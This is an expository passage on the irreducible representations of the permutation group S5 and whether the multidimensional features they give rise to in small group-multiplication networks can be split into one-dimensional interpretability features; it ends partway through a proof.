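# Higher-dimensional irreducible representations of non-abelian groups as features in neural networks

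## What is an irreducible representation, and why do some groups need more than a circle?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers called activation vectors, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these vectors encode. They often treat a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network encodes, as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A vector's component along that direction then measures how strongly the property is present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model trained to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder produces one coefficient per atom, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each atom by its coefficient and adds up the results.

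Some properties can't be represented by a single direction. The position of a clock hand, for example, needs two coordinates together. Small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group often store those elements through the group's irreducible representations (irreps), which are systems of matrices that reproduce the group's multiplication and can't be split into smaller ones. Lines and circles are enough for clock arithmetic, but the permutations of five objects have irreps that need four, five and six dimensions. The group's structure determines these dimensions, regardless of the network.

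### Groups and cosets

A permutation of five objects in five numbered places rearranges them so that each place still holds exactly one object. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 such permutations. Doing one permutation after another also gives a permutation, and we write xy for doing y first and then x.

The order in which two permutations are applied can change the result. Suppose s swaps the contents of places 1 and 2, and t swaps the contents of places 2 and 3. Under st, t acts first and leaves the object in place 1 where it is, and s then moves it to place 2. Under ts, s first moves that object to place 2, and t then moves it to place 3. So st and ts are different permutations.

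The 120 permutations form a group, written S5. A group is a set with an associative way of combining two elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element that undoes it. A group is abelian if xy = yx for every pair of elements and non-abelian otherwise. S5 is non-abelian because st ≠ ts. The simplest abelian groups are the cyclic ones. The cyclic group of n elements consists of the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, with addition that wraps round at n like the hours on a clock.

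A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group. For example, the 24 permutations in S5 that leave the object in place 5 where it is form a subgroup H, which is a copy of S4, the group of permutations of four objects. Multiplying every element of a subgroup H by a fixed element g gives the left coset gH if g is on the left and the right coset Hg if g is on the right. In this example, gH contains the permutations that send the object in place 5 to the same place as g does, and Hg contains the permutations that bring the same object into place 5 as g does. There are five left cosets and five right cosets, each with 24 elements, and each set of five covers S5 without overlap. gH and Hg are always equal in an abelian group, but they usually differ in S5.

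Another subgroup comes from parity. Every permutation can be written as a sequence of swaps, and for a given permutation the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. The 60 even permutations form the subgroup A5, and the 60 odd ones form its only other coset.

### Turning group elements into matrices

A representation of a group assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), which means the matrix for a product of two elements is the product of their matrices. If the matrices are n×n, the representation has dimension n. S5, the group of permutations of five objects, has a representation of dimension five in which each permutation's matrix shuffles the five coordinates of a vector the way the permutation shuffles the objects. Its sign representation has dimension one and sends even permutations to +1 and odd ones to −1. Every group also has the trivial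 representation, which sends every element to 1.

The five-dimensional representation contains smaller ones. Shuffling the coordinates of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) changes nothing, so every matrix maps the line through that vector into itself. Shuffling also doesn't change the sum of a vector's coordinates, so every matrix maps the four-dimensional space of vectors with sum zero into itself. A subspace that all the matrices map into itself is called invariant, and a representation is irreducible if its only invariant subspaces are zero and the whole space.

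Every representation of a finite group is built from irreps. *Representation Theory of Finite Groups* (Singh, 2010) gives the standard proof, at undergraduate level, which works by averaging. Let W be an invariant subspace and let π be any projection onto W, meaning a linear map that sends the whole space into W and leaves the vectors of W fixed. The vectors that π sends to zero form a complement to W, but this complement is usually not invariant. Averaging ρ(t)⁻¹πρ(t) over all group elements t gives another projection onto W. This projection commutes with every ρ(g), because replacing t by tg only reorders the terms of the sum, so the vectors it sends to zero form an invariant complement. The representation therefore splits into two smaller ones, and the same argument applies to each until only irreps remain. In a suitable basis, every matrix is then block-diagonal, with one block per irrep.

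Work on trained networks often uses two more notions, the orbit and the character. The orbit of a vector v is the set of points ρ(g)v for every g in the group. If a network stored each element g as the vector ρ(g)v, a plot of its activations would show the orbit. The character of a representation is the trace of its matrices, χ(g) = tr ρ(g), the sum of the diagonal entries. It does not depend on the choice of basis, and it takes the same value on x and any conjugate gxg⁻¹. For real matrices of dimension d, χ(g) never exceeds d, and it reaches d only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), a study of networks that learn group multiplication, derives this from the eigenvalues. Some power of g is the identity, so the eigenvalues of ρ(g) are roots of unity, and d of those can sum to d only if they all equal 1.

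### Why abelian groups stop at the circle

The cyclic group of n elements has a representation by rotations of the plane. The number k goes to the rotation through k/n of a full turn:

$$\rho(k)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{2\pi k}{n} & -\sin\frac{2\pi k}{n}\\[4pt] \sin\frac{2\pi k}{n} & \cos\frac{2\pi k}{n}\end{pmatrix}$$

The cyclic group of order n can be represented by rotations of the plane, with each number k sent to a rotation by 2πk/n, because adding two numbers adds their angles. For n greater than 2, this representation is irreducible over the real numbers, since some of the rotations leave no line in place. The orbit of any non-zero vector is a ring of n evenly spaced points. The character is 2 cos(2πk/n), which equals 2 only at k = 0. Multiplying all the angles by a whole number j gives further irreducible representations (irreps), whose points go round the circle j times as k runs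 through its values. Chughtai and colleagues list all the real irreps of the cyclic group as these rotations for j between 0 and n/2, the trivial representation and, if n is even, a representation that alternates between +1 and −1.

Products of cyclic groups still need only circles. An element of such a product is a pair, such as an hour on a twelve-hour clock and a month of the year. If the hour is placed on one circle and the month on another, the four coordinates lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The 4 × 4 matrices that act on these coordinates split into two 2 × 2 blocks, one for each circle, so this representation is reducible. The product group also has irreps that combine the hour and the month. These rotate a plane by the sum of an hour angle and a month angle, so their orbits also lie on a circle.

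Every complex irrep of an abelian group is one-dimensional. To prove this, let ρ be such an irrep and g any element of the group. The matrix ρ(g) has an eigenvector, because every complex square matrix does.

1. The matrix ρ(g) has an eigenvalue λ. Let W be the space of all vectors v with ρ(g)v = λv.
2. Take any element h and any v in W. Because gh = hg, we have ρ(g)ρ(h)v = ρ(h)ρ(g)v = λρ(h)v, so ρ(h)v lies in W too.
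3. W is therefore a non-zero invariant subspace. Since ρ is irreducible, W is the whole space, and ρ(g) simply multiplies every vector by λ.
4. The same holds for every g, each with its own λ. Matrices of this kind map every line into itself, so every line is an invariant subspace, and an irrep with that property must be a line.

This is an application of Schur's lemma for complex representations, by which any matrix that commutes with all the matrices of an irrep is a multiple of the identity. Etingof, Golberg and colleagues (2009) warn in *Introduction to representation theory* that this form of the lemma is false over the real numbers. For example, a quarter turn of the plane commutes with every other rotation but is not a multiple of the identity. The circle is a separate case because of this failure.

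Networks have real weights, so the real case is the one that counts here. Let ρ now be a real irrep of an abelian group, and treat its matrices for a moment as complex ones. By the argument above they share an eigenvector, which one can write as u + iw with u and w real. The eigenvalue of ρ(g) is a root of unity, cos θ + i sin θ, where the angle θ depends on g. Separating real and imaginary parts gives

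$$\rho(g)u=\cos\theta\,u-\sin\theta\,w,\qquad \rho(g)w=\sin\theta\,u+\cos\theta\,w.$$

So u and w span a real invariant subspace of dimension one or two. Since the representation is irreducible, this subspace is the whole space. If it has dimension one, ρ(g) is +1 or −1. If it has dimension two, ρ(g) is a rotation in a suitable basis.

### The dimensions that a non-abelian group needs

Singh also proves the converse: if every complex irrep of a finite group has dimension one, the group is abelian. Every finite group has a representation that assigns a different matrix to each element. If all the group's irreps were one-dimensional, those matrices would all be diagonal in a single basis, and diagonal matrices commute. A non-abelian group must therefore have at least one complex irrep of dimension two or more.

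The dihedral group consists of the n rotations and n reflections that map a regular n-sided polygon onto itself. It is non-abelian for n ≥ 3, since rotating and then reflecting differs from reflecting and then rotating, but its irreps all have dimension one or two. Singh proves this using cosets. Let A be an abelian subgroup of a finite group G, with |A| and |G| elements respectively. In any complex irrep ρ of G, the matrices of A share an eigenvector v. Pick one element g from each coset gA and form the vectors ρ(g)v. Since elements of A only rescale v, these vectors span an invariant subspace, which must be the whole space because ρ is irreducible. The dimension is therefore at most the number of cosets, |G|/|A|. The rotations of the polygon form an abelian subgroup with two cosets, so the dihedral group's irreps have dimension at most two. In a two-dimensional irrep, the orbit of a typical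 vector has up to 2n points, compared with n for the cyclic group, but they all still lie on a circle.

So being non-abelian does not by itself take a group beyond the plane, and for S5 the coset bound is too loose to settle anything. The largest abelian subgroup of S5 has six elements, which leaves room for dimensions up to 20. A much sharper constraint comes from the dimension rule. If a group has k different complex irreps, with dimensions d₁ to dₖ, then

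$$d_1^2+d_2^2+\cdots+d_k^2=|G|.$$

The number k equals the number of conjugacy classes, the sets formed by grouping each element with all its conjugates.

The rule that the squared dimensions of a group's irreps add up to |G| dates from the start of representation theory. According to Etingof and colleagues, Frobenius created the representation theory of finite groups in 1896 to explain an observation in a letter from Dedekind. Dedekind had taken a group's multiplication table, replaced each element with a variable, and computed the determinant of the resulting matrix. In the cases he checked, the determinant factored into irreducible polynomials, each of which occurred as many times as its degree. These degrees are the dimensions of the irreps. A factor of degree d occurs d times, so it contributes d² to the total degree of the determinant, which is |G|. Textbooks now usually prove the rule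 by letting the group act on the |G|-dimensional space of functions on itself, where an irrep of dimension d occurs d times.

| Group | Elements | Dimensions of the complex irreps | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic group of 5 elements | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Dihedral group of the pentagon | 10 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10 |
| S4 | 24 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 24 |
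| A5 | 60 | 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 1 + 9 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 60 |
| S5 | 120 | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120 |

The rule holds for complex irreps but can fail for real ones, as Chughtai and colleagues note. Over the real numbers, the cyclic group of five elements has one irrep of dimension 1 and two of dimension 2, so the squared dimensions sum to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 rather than 5. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that all irreps of permutation groups such as S4 and S5 are real, so the rule also holds for these groups over the real numbers.

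S5 has irreducible representations of dimensions one and four, but none of dimension two or three. Any representation of S5 on a line, in a plane or in three-dimensional space is therefore a sum of copies of the trivial and sign representations, which distinguish only even permutations from odd ones. So the 120 permutations cannot be placed as distinct points on a circle in a way that respects the group's multiplication. A network could in principle memorise 120 arbitrary points in a plane, but it needs at least four dimensions if multiplying by a fixed permutation is to move the stored vectors by a fixed matrix and the permutations are to stay distinct.

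### The standard representation of S5

One of the smallest irreps that distinguish all the permutations in S5 is the standard representation, the action of S5 on the four-dimensional space of five-component vectors whose entries sum to zero. To see that it is irreducible, suppose an invariant subspace contains a non-zero vector v. The entries of v sum to zero but are not all zero, so two of them differ, say those in places i and j. Swapping these two entries and subtracting the result from v gives a non-zero multiple of eᵢ − eⱼ, where eᵢ is the basis vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. The subspace therefore contains eᵢ − eⱼ and, by permuting the places, every difference of two basis vectors. These differences span the sum-zero space.

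To see its geometry, project the five basis vectors onto that space. Projecting means subtracting from each vector its component along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which for a basis vector amounts to subtracting 1/5 from every entry. The projection of e₁ is

$$b_1=\left(\tfrac45,-\tfrac15,-\tfrac15,-\tfrac15,-\tfrac15\right),$$

and b₂ to b₅ have the 4/5 in the other places. The squared length of each is 16/25 + 4 × 1/25 = 4/5. The inner product of two different ones collects two terms of −4/25 and three terms of 1/25, which makes −1/5. The cosine of the angle between them is −1/5 divided by 4/5, or −1/4, and the angle is about 104.5 degrees.

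Every pair is separated by the same angle, so these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Three evenly spaced vectors in a plane point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, with cosine −1/2, and four in ordinary space point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with cosine −1/3. The five vectors extend this pattern to four dimensions. They sum to zero, so any four of them determine the fifth.

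The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of objects that stay in place. Removing the invariant line subtracts 1, so the character of the standard representation, χ(g), is the number of unmoved objects minus one. Singh builds the remaining irreps of S5 from this representation. Multiplying its matrices by the sign representation gives the second four-dimensional irrep. The tensor product of two copies of the standard representation has dimension 16 and splits into an antisymmetric part of dimension 6 and a symmetric part of dimension 10. The antisymmetric part is irreducible. The symmetric part consists of the trivial representation, the standard representation and a five-dimensional irrep. Multiplying this last irrep by the sign representation gives the second five-dimensional irrep. The characters are as follows, with the number of permutations of each type in brackets. A 3-cycle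 moves three objects round in a ring, and 4-cycles and 5-cycles do the same with four and five objects.

| Irrep | Identity (1) | One swap (10) | 3-cycle (20) | Two swaps (15) | 4-cycle (30) | Swap and 3-cycle (20) | 5-cycle (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Standard × sign | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
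| Five-dimensional (a) | 5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five-dimensional (b) | 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A real-valued character belongs to an irrep exactly when the average of its square over the group is 1. For the standard representation, the squares sum to 16 + 10 × 4 + 20 + 20 + 24 = 120, so the average over the 120 permutations is 1. In every row of dimension four or more, the character equals the dimension only at the identity. Each of these five irreps therefore assigns a different matrix to each permutation.

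The table also explains the dimensions of A5's irreps. Even permutations all have sign +1, so the two four-dimensional irreps become the same when restricted to A5, as do the two five-dimensional ones. The six-dimensional irrep has character zero on every odd permutation, so by a theorem that Singh proves, it splits into two three-dimensional irreps when restricted to A5. One of these represents A5 as the group of rotations of a regular icosahedron.

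### Five points or 120

The vectors b₁ to b₅ form a single orbit. A permutation shuffles them the same way it shuffles the five places, so applying all 120 permutations to b₅ produces only five points, with 24 permutations sending b₅ to each. Two permutations send b₅ to the same point exactly when they send the object in place 5 to the same place, or equivalently, when they lie in the same left coset of the subgroup H described earlier.

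The entries of v = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) sum to zero too, so it lies in the same four-dimensional space. Because its entries are all different, each permutation sends it to a different point, and its orbit has 120 points, all at distance √10 from the origin. Other vectors have orbits of intermediate size; the orbit of (3, 3, −2, −2, −2) has ten points. In general, the number of points is 120 divided by the number of permutations that leave the vector unchanged.

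If n is prime, every non-zero vector in a two-dimensional irrep of the cyclic group of n elements has an orbit of n points that form a regular polygon, and only the polygon's size and starting angle vary. In the standard representation of S5, the number of points varies too. The orbit of b₅ has five points, while the orbit of (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) has 120, scattered over a sphere in four dimensions. The number of points affects what one can read from a single stored vector. The image of b₅ gives the destination of one object and leaves 24 permutations possible, whereas the image of (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) identifies the permutation.

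### The task and the network

Chughtai et al. and Wu et al. both train small networks to predict the product xy of two group elements x and y. For S5, this is a classification problem with 120 possible answers and 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible input pairs. The task is useful for interpretability because mathematicians have already described it completely, so researchers can compare what they find inside the network with a known list of candidates. Earlier interpretability work studied addition modulo 113, which is the same task for the cyclic group of 113 elements.

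The network has one hidden layer. In the main experiment of Chughtai and colleagues, x and y each enter as a list of 120 numbers, all zero except for a 1 that marks the element. A left embedding matrix turns the list for x into a vector of 256 numbers, and a right embedding matrix does the same for y. The network joins the two vectors end to end and passes the result through a linear layer to 128 hidden neurons. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and a final unembedding matrix turns the 128 values into 120 scores, one for each candidate answer. The researchers train the network on 40 per cent of the multiplication table for 250,000 passes, with weight decay (a pressure towards small weights), and test it on the remaining pairs.

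Nothing non-linear happens between the embeddings and the hidden layer, so one can merge the two steps. In the form that Wu and colleagues use, which adds a bias at the output, the score of a candidate answer z is

$$f(z\mid x,y)=c(z)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,l_i(x)+r_i(y)\,\big],$$

where m is the number of hidden neurons and c(z) is the bias. Neuron i looks up one number for x and another for y, adds them, applies the ReLU, and contributes to the score of each z with weight uᵢ(z). The answer is the z with the highest score.

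The left and right functions have to differ. If lᵢ and rᵢ were the same for every neuron, the network would give (x, y) and (y, x) identical scores, but only 840 of the 14,400 ordered pairs in S5 commute.

Each lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ assigns a number to every group element, so for S5 it is a list of 120 numbers. The space of all such lists splits into orthogonal subspaces, one for each irrep. For an irrep of dimension d, the subspace has dimension d² and is spanned by the entries of the matrices ρ(g), each read as a function of g. For S5 these subspaces have dimensions 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36, which add up to 120, as the dimension rule requires. Chughtai and colleagues project a network's weights onto these subspaces to measure how much of each irrep a layer contains.

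The squared dimensions can cause confusion when papers report the size of what a network has learned. The standard representation acts on a four-dimensional space, so a layer that stores ρ(g)a for one fixed vector a needs only four dimensions. A layer that stores the entire matrix ρ(g) holds four such vectors, one for each column, and spans sixteen dimensions.

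## In what sense can such a subspace not be split into one-dimensional features?

Choosing a basis trivially splits the four-dimensional subspace that holds the standard representation of S5 into four lines. Researchers who call such a subspace indivisible mean something stronger, and they can mean any of three claims. The algebraic claim is that the group's matrices preserve no line in the subspace. The computational claim is that a network can't update one coordinate without using the others. The statistical claim is that the stored points don't break up into separate one-dimensional properties. These claims are easy to confuse because all three hold for many points spaced evenly around a circle. For S5, whether the statistical claim holds depends on which orbit the network stores.

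### The group preserves no line

In the standard representation, the component of a stored vector w along the direction (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) is (w₁ − w₂)/√2. A researcher who found a network using this number might call it a feature. Swapping the contents of places 2 and 3 changes the component to (w₁ − w₃)/√2, which can't be worked out from w₁ − w₂ alone. The permuted copies of (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) are the 20 differences eᵢ − eⱼ from the proof of irreducibility, and they span the whole space. Keeping track of this component under every permutation therefore requires all four dimensions.

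The same happens from any other starting direction, because the permuted copies of a non-zero vector span a non-zero invariant subspace, and the only such subspace of an irrep is the whole space.

The subspace cannot be split when the whole group acts on it, but it can be split under the subgroup H alone. The 24 permutations in H, which leave the object in place 5 fixed, all send b₅ to itself, so they preserve the line through b₅ and the three-dimensional space perpendicular to it. A network that multiplied only by elements of H could treat the component along b₅ as a separate feature. The algebraic claim does not depend on which points are stored, because the same matrices act on the five-point orbit of b₅ and the 120-point orbit of (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2).

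### Each entry of a product needs a row and a column

Chughtai and colleagues propose that a network combines x and y by multiplying ρ(x) and ρ(y) and then comparing the product with each candidate answer. In the standard representation, each entry of the product is

$$[\rho(x)\rho(y)]_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\rho(x)_{ik}\,\rho(y)_{kj},$$

which takes a whole row of ρ(x) and a whole column of ρ(y). A network that kept only the top left entry of each matrix couldn't calculate even the top left entry of the product.

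Part of the calculation does split, though. Column j of the product is ρ(x) times column j of ρ(y), and the other columns of ρ(y) play no part in it. So the sixteen numbers in ρ(y) fall into four columns of four, and a network can update each column without the other three. It can't go any further than that. Let c be one column and u any direction. After multiplication by ρ(x), the component along u is

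$$u\cdot\rho(x)c=\big(\rho(x)^{\top}u\big)\cdot c.$$

The new component, u · ρ(x)c = (ρ(x)ᵀu) · c, is determined by the old component u · c only if ρ(x)ᵀu is a multiple of u. For that to hold for every x, the line through u would have to be invariant, and there is no such line. So if a network actually multiplies the matrices, it cannot update any single component from its old value alone for every x.

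Researchers disagree about whether trained networks do this. Wu and colleagues find that the number a neuron looks up for each input is the projection of a stored vector onto a single direction. No single neuron has a full row or column, so the computational claim can only apply to many neurons together. A network that had memorised the multiplication table wouldn't need to update coordinates at all.

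*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes, in an appendix, how one could test the claim by intervening on a network. The test replaces the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the corresponding part from another input. If the network's answer always becomes the answer for the other input, the subspace is a "representation space". A representation space is reducible if it divides into two orthogonal representation spaces, and running the network on each part separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as running it on both together.

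Engels and colleagues say that for group multiplication this definition implies the standard group-theoretic one, which they describe as "reducibility into a tensor product representation". They don't give a proof, and the standard definition concerns direct sums, in which the matrices have separate blocks, rather than tensor products, so the remark is probably best read as a suggestion. They decided against using this test as their main definition because it needs a chosen task and a fixed set of prompts, and they wanted to search a model for features without specifying either in advance.

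### Definitions based on the distribution of points

Their main definition is statistical. Engels and colleagues define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a d-dimensional vector to each input in some subset of the possible inputs, and they call the feature active on that subset. The frequencies of the inputs then give a probability distribution over the vectors. A feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they fall into two groups, a and b, which satisfy at least one of two conditions:

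- The distribution is separable, meaning that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Knowing a then gives no information about b. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places mentioned in a text.
- The distribution is a mixture, meaning that p(a, b) = w p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)p(a, b) for some w between 0 and 1. The symbol δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0, so for a fraction w of the inputs only a varies. The remaining inputs must not overlap with these. Their example is a one-hot code for the breed of a dog, a list of numbers with a 1 for the right breed and 0 for every other.

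Each of the two conditions rules out a different case. Latitude and longitude usually occur together, but they are independent facts about a place. Two breeds of dog are far from independent, since a dog of one breed isn't of the other, but describing them doesn't require a joint feature.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace each with a matter of degree. The separability index is

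$$S(\mathbf f)=\min I(\mathbf a;\mathbf b),$$

where I is the mutual information (how much, on average, knowing a reduces one's uncertainty about b) and the minimum runs over all the ways of rotating and splitting the coordinates. An index of zero means that some split gives independent parts. The ε-mixture index is

$$M_\varepsilon(\mathbf f)=\max_{\mathbf v,\,c}\;P\Big(|\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f+c|<\varepsilon\sqrt{E[(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f+c)^2]}\Big).$$

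The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits inside a thin flat slab, over all angles and positions of the slab. The number ε sets the slab's thickness relative to the spread of the points around it, and Engels and colleagues use 0.1. If one slab can hold many of the points, those points probably belong to a lower-dimensional feature. A good candidate for an irreducible feature therefore has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

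They estimate separability and the mixture index only in two dimensions. For separability, they rotate the points through 1,000 angles, sort them into a 40 by 40 grid at each angle and calculate the mutual information from the counts. For the mixture index, they adjust the slab by gradient descent. When a candidate feature has more than two dimensions, as in their search for circles of weekdays and months in language models, they first run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which the points vary most. They then score the planes formed by pairs of consecutive components and average the scores.

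### Why principal component analysis finds no preferred axis

For the orbit of a vector in an irrep, PCA has nothing to go on. The covariance of the points is the same in every direction, and the proof is short. Choose coordinates in which the matrices ρ(g) are orthogonal, as they already are for permutations, and average vvᵀ over the orbit:

$$C=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g}\rho(g)\,vv^{\top}\rho(g)^{\top}.$$

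For any element h, the product ρ(h)Cρ(h)ᵀ contains the same terms in a different order, so it equals C, and therefore ρ(h)C = Cρ(h). Since C is symmetric, it has a real eigenvalue λ, and the eigenspace argument used earlier for abelian groups then gives C = λI. Taking the trace of both sides gives dλ = |v|², and so

$$C=\frac{|v|^2}{d}\,I.$$

*Finite tight frames and some applications* (Cotfas and Gazeau, 2008) proves this for real and complex irreps and notes that it also holds for any finite union of orbits. Schur's lemma fails over the real numbers, but the result still holds because C is symmetric. The points of such an orbit also sum to zero, as *Topics on mathematical crystallography* (2014) points out, so C is their covariance matrix.

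In the standard representation, the orbit of (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) has variance 10/4 = 2.5 in every direction, and the orbit of b₅ has variance 1/5. If every permutation occurs equally often, PCA finds four equal variances. This can help to locate the four-dimensional space among other activity in the network, but noise or uneven sampling determines which axes PCA returns within it. An average over PCA planes would also depend on that noise or uneven sampling.

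Equal variance in every direction also means that any two perpendicular coordinates are uncorrelated. For a normal distribution this implies that they are independent, which is why Engels and colleagues use the normal distribution as an example of a separable feature, but the coordinates of an orbit are usually dependent. In the 120-point orbit, for example, swapping places 1 and 2 reverses the sign of w₁ − w₂ and leaves w₃ − w₄ unchanged, so the correlation between these differences is zero. But if w₁ − w₂ is 4, the values 2 and −2 are already in places 1 and 2, so w₃ − w₄ can't be larger than 2. Without that information it could be as large as 4.

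### The claims can disagree

None of these papers compares the algebraic and statistical claims on particular orbits. Except where a source is named, the comparisons and conclusions below are deductions from the definitions, not published results.

The dihedral group of the square has a two-dimensional irrep in which the orbit of (1, 1) is the four corners (±1, ±1). The representation is irreducible because the group preserves no line through the origin. A quarter turn, for example, exchanges the horizontal and vertical axes. Yet the feature is separable, because all four corners are equally common and the two coordinates are therefore independent, like two coin flips.

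Statistical irreducibility does not imply algebraic irreducibility either. Suppose a network stores a number modulo 113 on two circles, at angle θ on the first and 2θ on the second. The matrices preserve both planes, so the space splits algebraically into two pieces. But the position on either circle determines the position on the other, and no rotation of the four coordinates makes them independent. No slab of negligible thickness can hold more than four of the 113 points. By the statistical definitions, this is close to a single four-dimensional feature.

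Another problem is that the formula for the mixture condition, read literally, makes every finite orbit a mixture. One can pass a hyperplane through a single point, call that point the lower-dimensional part and leave the others outside it. Seven weekdays on a circle would then count as a mixture, which is clearly not what Engels and colleagues intended. Their explanation in words is stricter. It says that a and b are never active at the same time, so each point must have a = 0 or b = 0, and two perpendicular subspaces must together contain the whole orbit. This stricter reading and the mixture index are the useful tests here.

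As ε shrinks to zero, the mixture index for equally frequent points falls to the largest share of the points that lie on one hyperplane, which in two dimensions is a line.

| Points | Dimension | Largest share on one hyperplane | Splits into independent parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weekdays, evenly spaced on a circle | 2 | 2/7 | No |
| Four corners of a square | 2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Five-point orbit of b₅ | 4 | 4/5 | No |
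| 120-point orbit of (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) | 4 | 1/5 | No |

### Five yes-or-no features in four dimensions

The five-point orbit can be described with five one-dimensional features, where feature i records whether the permutation sends the object in place 5 to place i. Exactly one of the five is active for each permutation, and the stored vector is the corresponding bᵢ. The five vectors fit into four dimensions because they sum to zero. Each direction has its own meaning, and together they account for everything in the subspace. This is a reason to call the subspace five mutually exclusive one-dimensional features rather than one four-dimensional feature.

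This is a serious objection, partly because the same shape appears where there is no group. Classification networks tend to put their categories at the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent). *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that category representations converge to such corners at the final layer, a phenomenon known as neural collapse. For language models, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes related research in which a categorical concept corresponds to a polytope, typically a simplex, with the members of the category at its corners. Five evenly spaced vectors are therefore not evidence of a group representation by themselves, since five categories with no group structure, such as breeds of dog, could also produce them.

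The definitions support the objection. Engels and colleagues give a one-hot code along a simplex as an example of a mixture, and the five-point orbit can be split explicitly. With the origin at the centre of b₁ to b₄, which is the point −b₅/4, we can write a for the coordinate along b₅ and b for the three coordinates perpendicular to it. Only a is non-zero at b₅, and a is zero at the other four points, so the orbit meets even the stricter reading of the condition. Those four points form a regular tetrahedron, which splits in the same way into a point and a triangle, and the triangle splits into a point and a line segment, giving four one-dimensional coordinates in total.

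The mixture index gives the same result. A hyperplane through four of the points holds 80 per cent of them, and the figure is the same for any ε below 1 because no slab that thin can hold all five. But the orbit isn't separable, because five equally likely points can form a grid of independent combinations only if the grid is five by one, and then the points wouldn't span four dimensions. Mutually exclusive features always depend on each other, since the presence of one means the others are absent, so a method that looked only for independent parts would miss the split.

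A test in two dimensions could miss it as well. The sum-zero space contains a plane onto which b₁ to b₅ project as a regular pentagon. No line contains more than two corners of a pentagon, so the limiting mixture index in that plane is 2/5 rather than 4/5. PCA does not favor any plane over another, so a researcher could easily end up with a plane close to this one, see five points in a ring and conclude that the feature is circular. Projection can lower the mixture index but never raise it, so a high score in a plane is much more informative than a low one.

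One argument for the single feature is based on how the network uses it. Multiplying by x permutes the five answers. The object ends up in place i if, for some k, it was in place k before and x moves the contents of place k to place i. To update one answer, the network therefore needs all five old answers and five facts about x. This is the row and column requirement again, with yes-or-no entries instead of real numbers. I think this makes the rule for updating the answers indivisible, although the answers themselves can still be separated.

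In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggests that any multidimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, and asks when it is more natural not to. One sign would be continuity, such as a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues did find that the language model Mistral 7B shifts "very early" and "very late" on a given day towards the neighbouring days. Olah also asks whether some set of one-dimensional features is a particularly natural way to describe the space. For the five-point orbit, which is statistically reducible, both considerations favour separate features, because no permutation lies halfway between two others and b₁ to b₅ are a natural set of directions.

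### The 120-point orbit

No hyperplane in the four-dimensional space contains more than 24 of the 120 points in the orbit of (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2). This follows from a theorem in Pawlowski (2020), *The fraction of an $S_n$-orbit on a hyperplane*, which bounds how many rearrangements of a vector with distinct entries can lie on one hyperplane. For five entries, the bound is 24. The theorem covers hyperplanes through the origin and vectors whose entries don't sum to zero, so applying it here requires adding the same nonzero constant to every entry. This moves the whole orbit away from the origin without changing its shape, and any flat slice of the moved orbit lies in a hyperplane through the origin. Some hyperplanes in the four-dimensional space contain exactly 24 points, such as the one where the fifth entry is 2.

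The limiting mixture index is therefore 1/5, lower than the 2/7 for an ideal circle of weekdays. The stricter reading also fails, because it requires two perpendicular subspaces to cover all 120 points. Each subspace lies inside a hyperplane, so together they can cover at most 48.

The orbit isn't separable. If it split into independent parts a and b, every value of a would occur with every value of b.

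1. The closest pairs of points in the orbit are √2 apart. They differ by a swap of two values that are one apart, such as 0 and 1.
2. If such a pair differed in both a and b, changing a alone would give another point of the orbit, closer than √2 to the one it started from. So the pair differs in only one of the two parts.
3. The difference between the pair is eᵢ − eⱼ, where i and j are the places involved, and every choice of i and j occurs somewhere in the orbit. Each of these vectors must therefore lie entirely in the space of a or entirely in the space of b.
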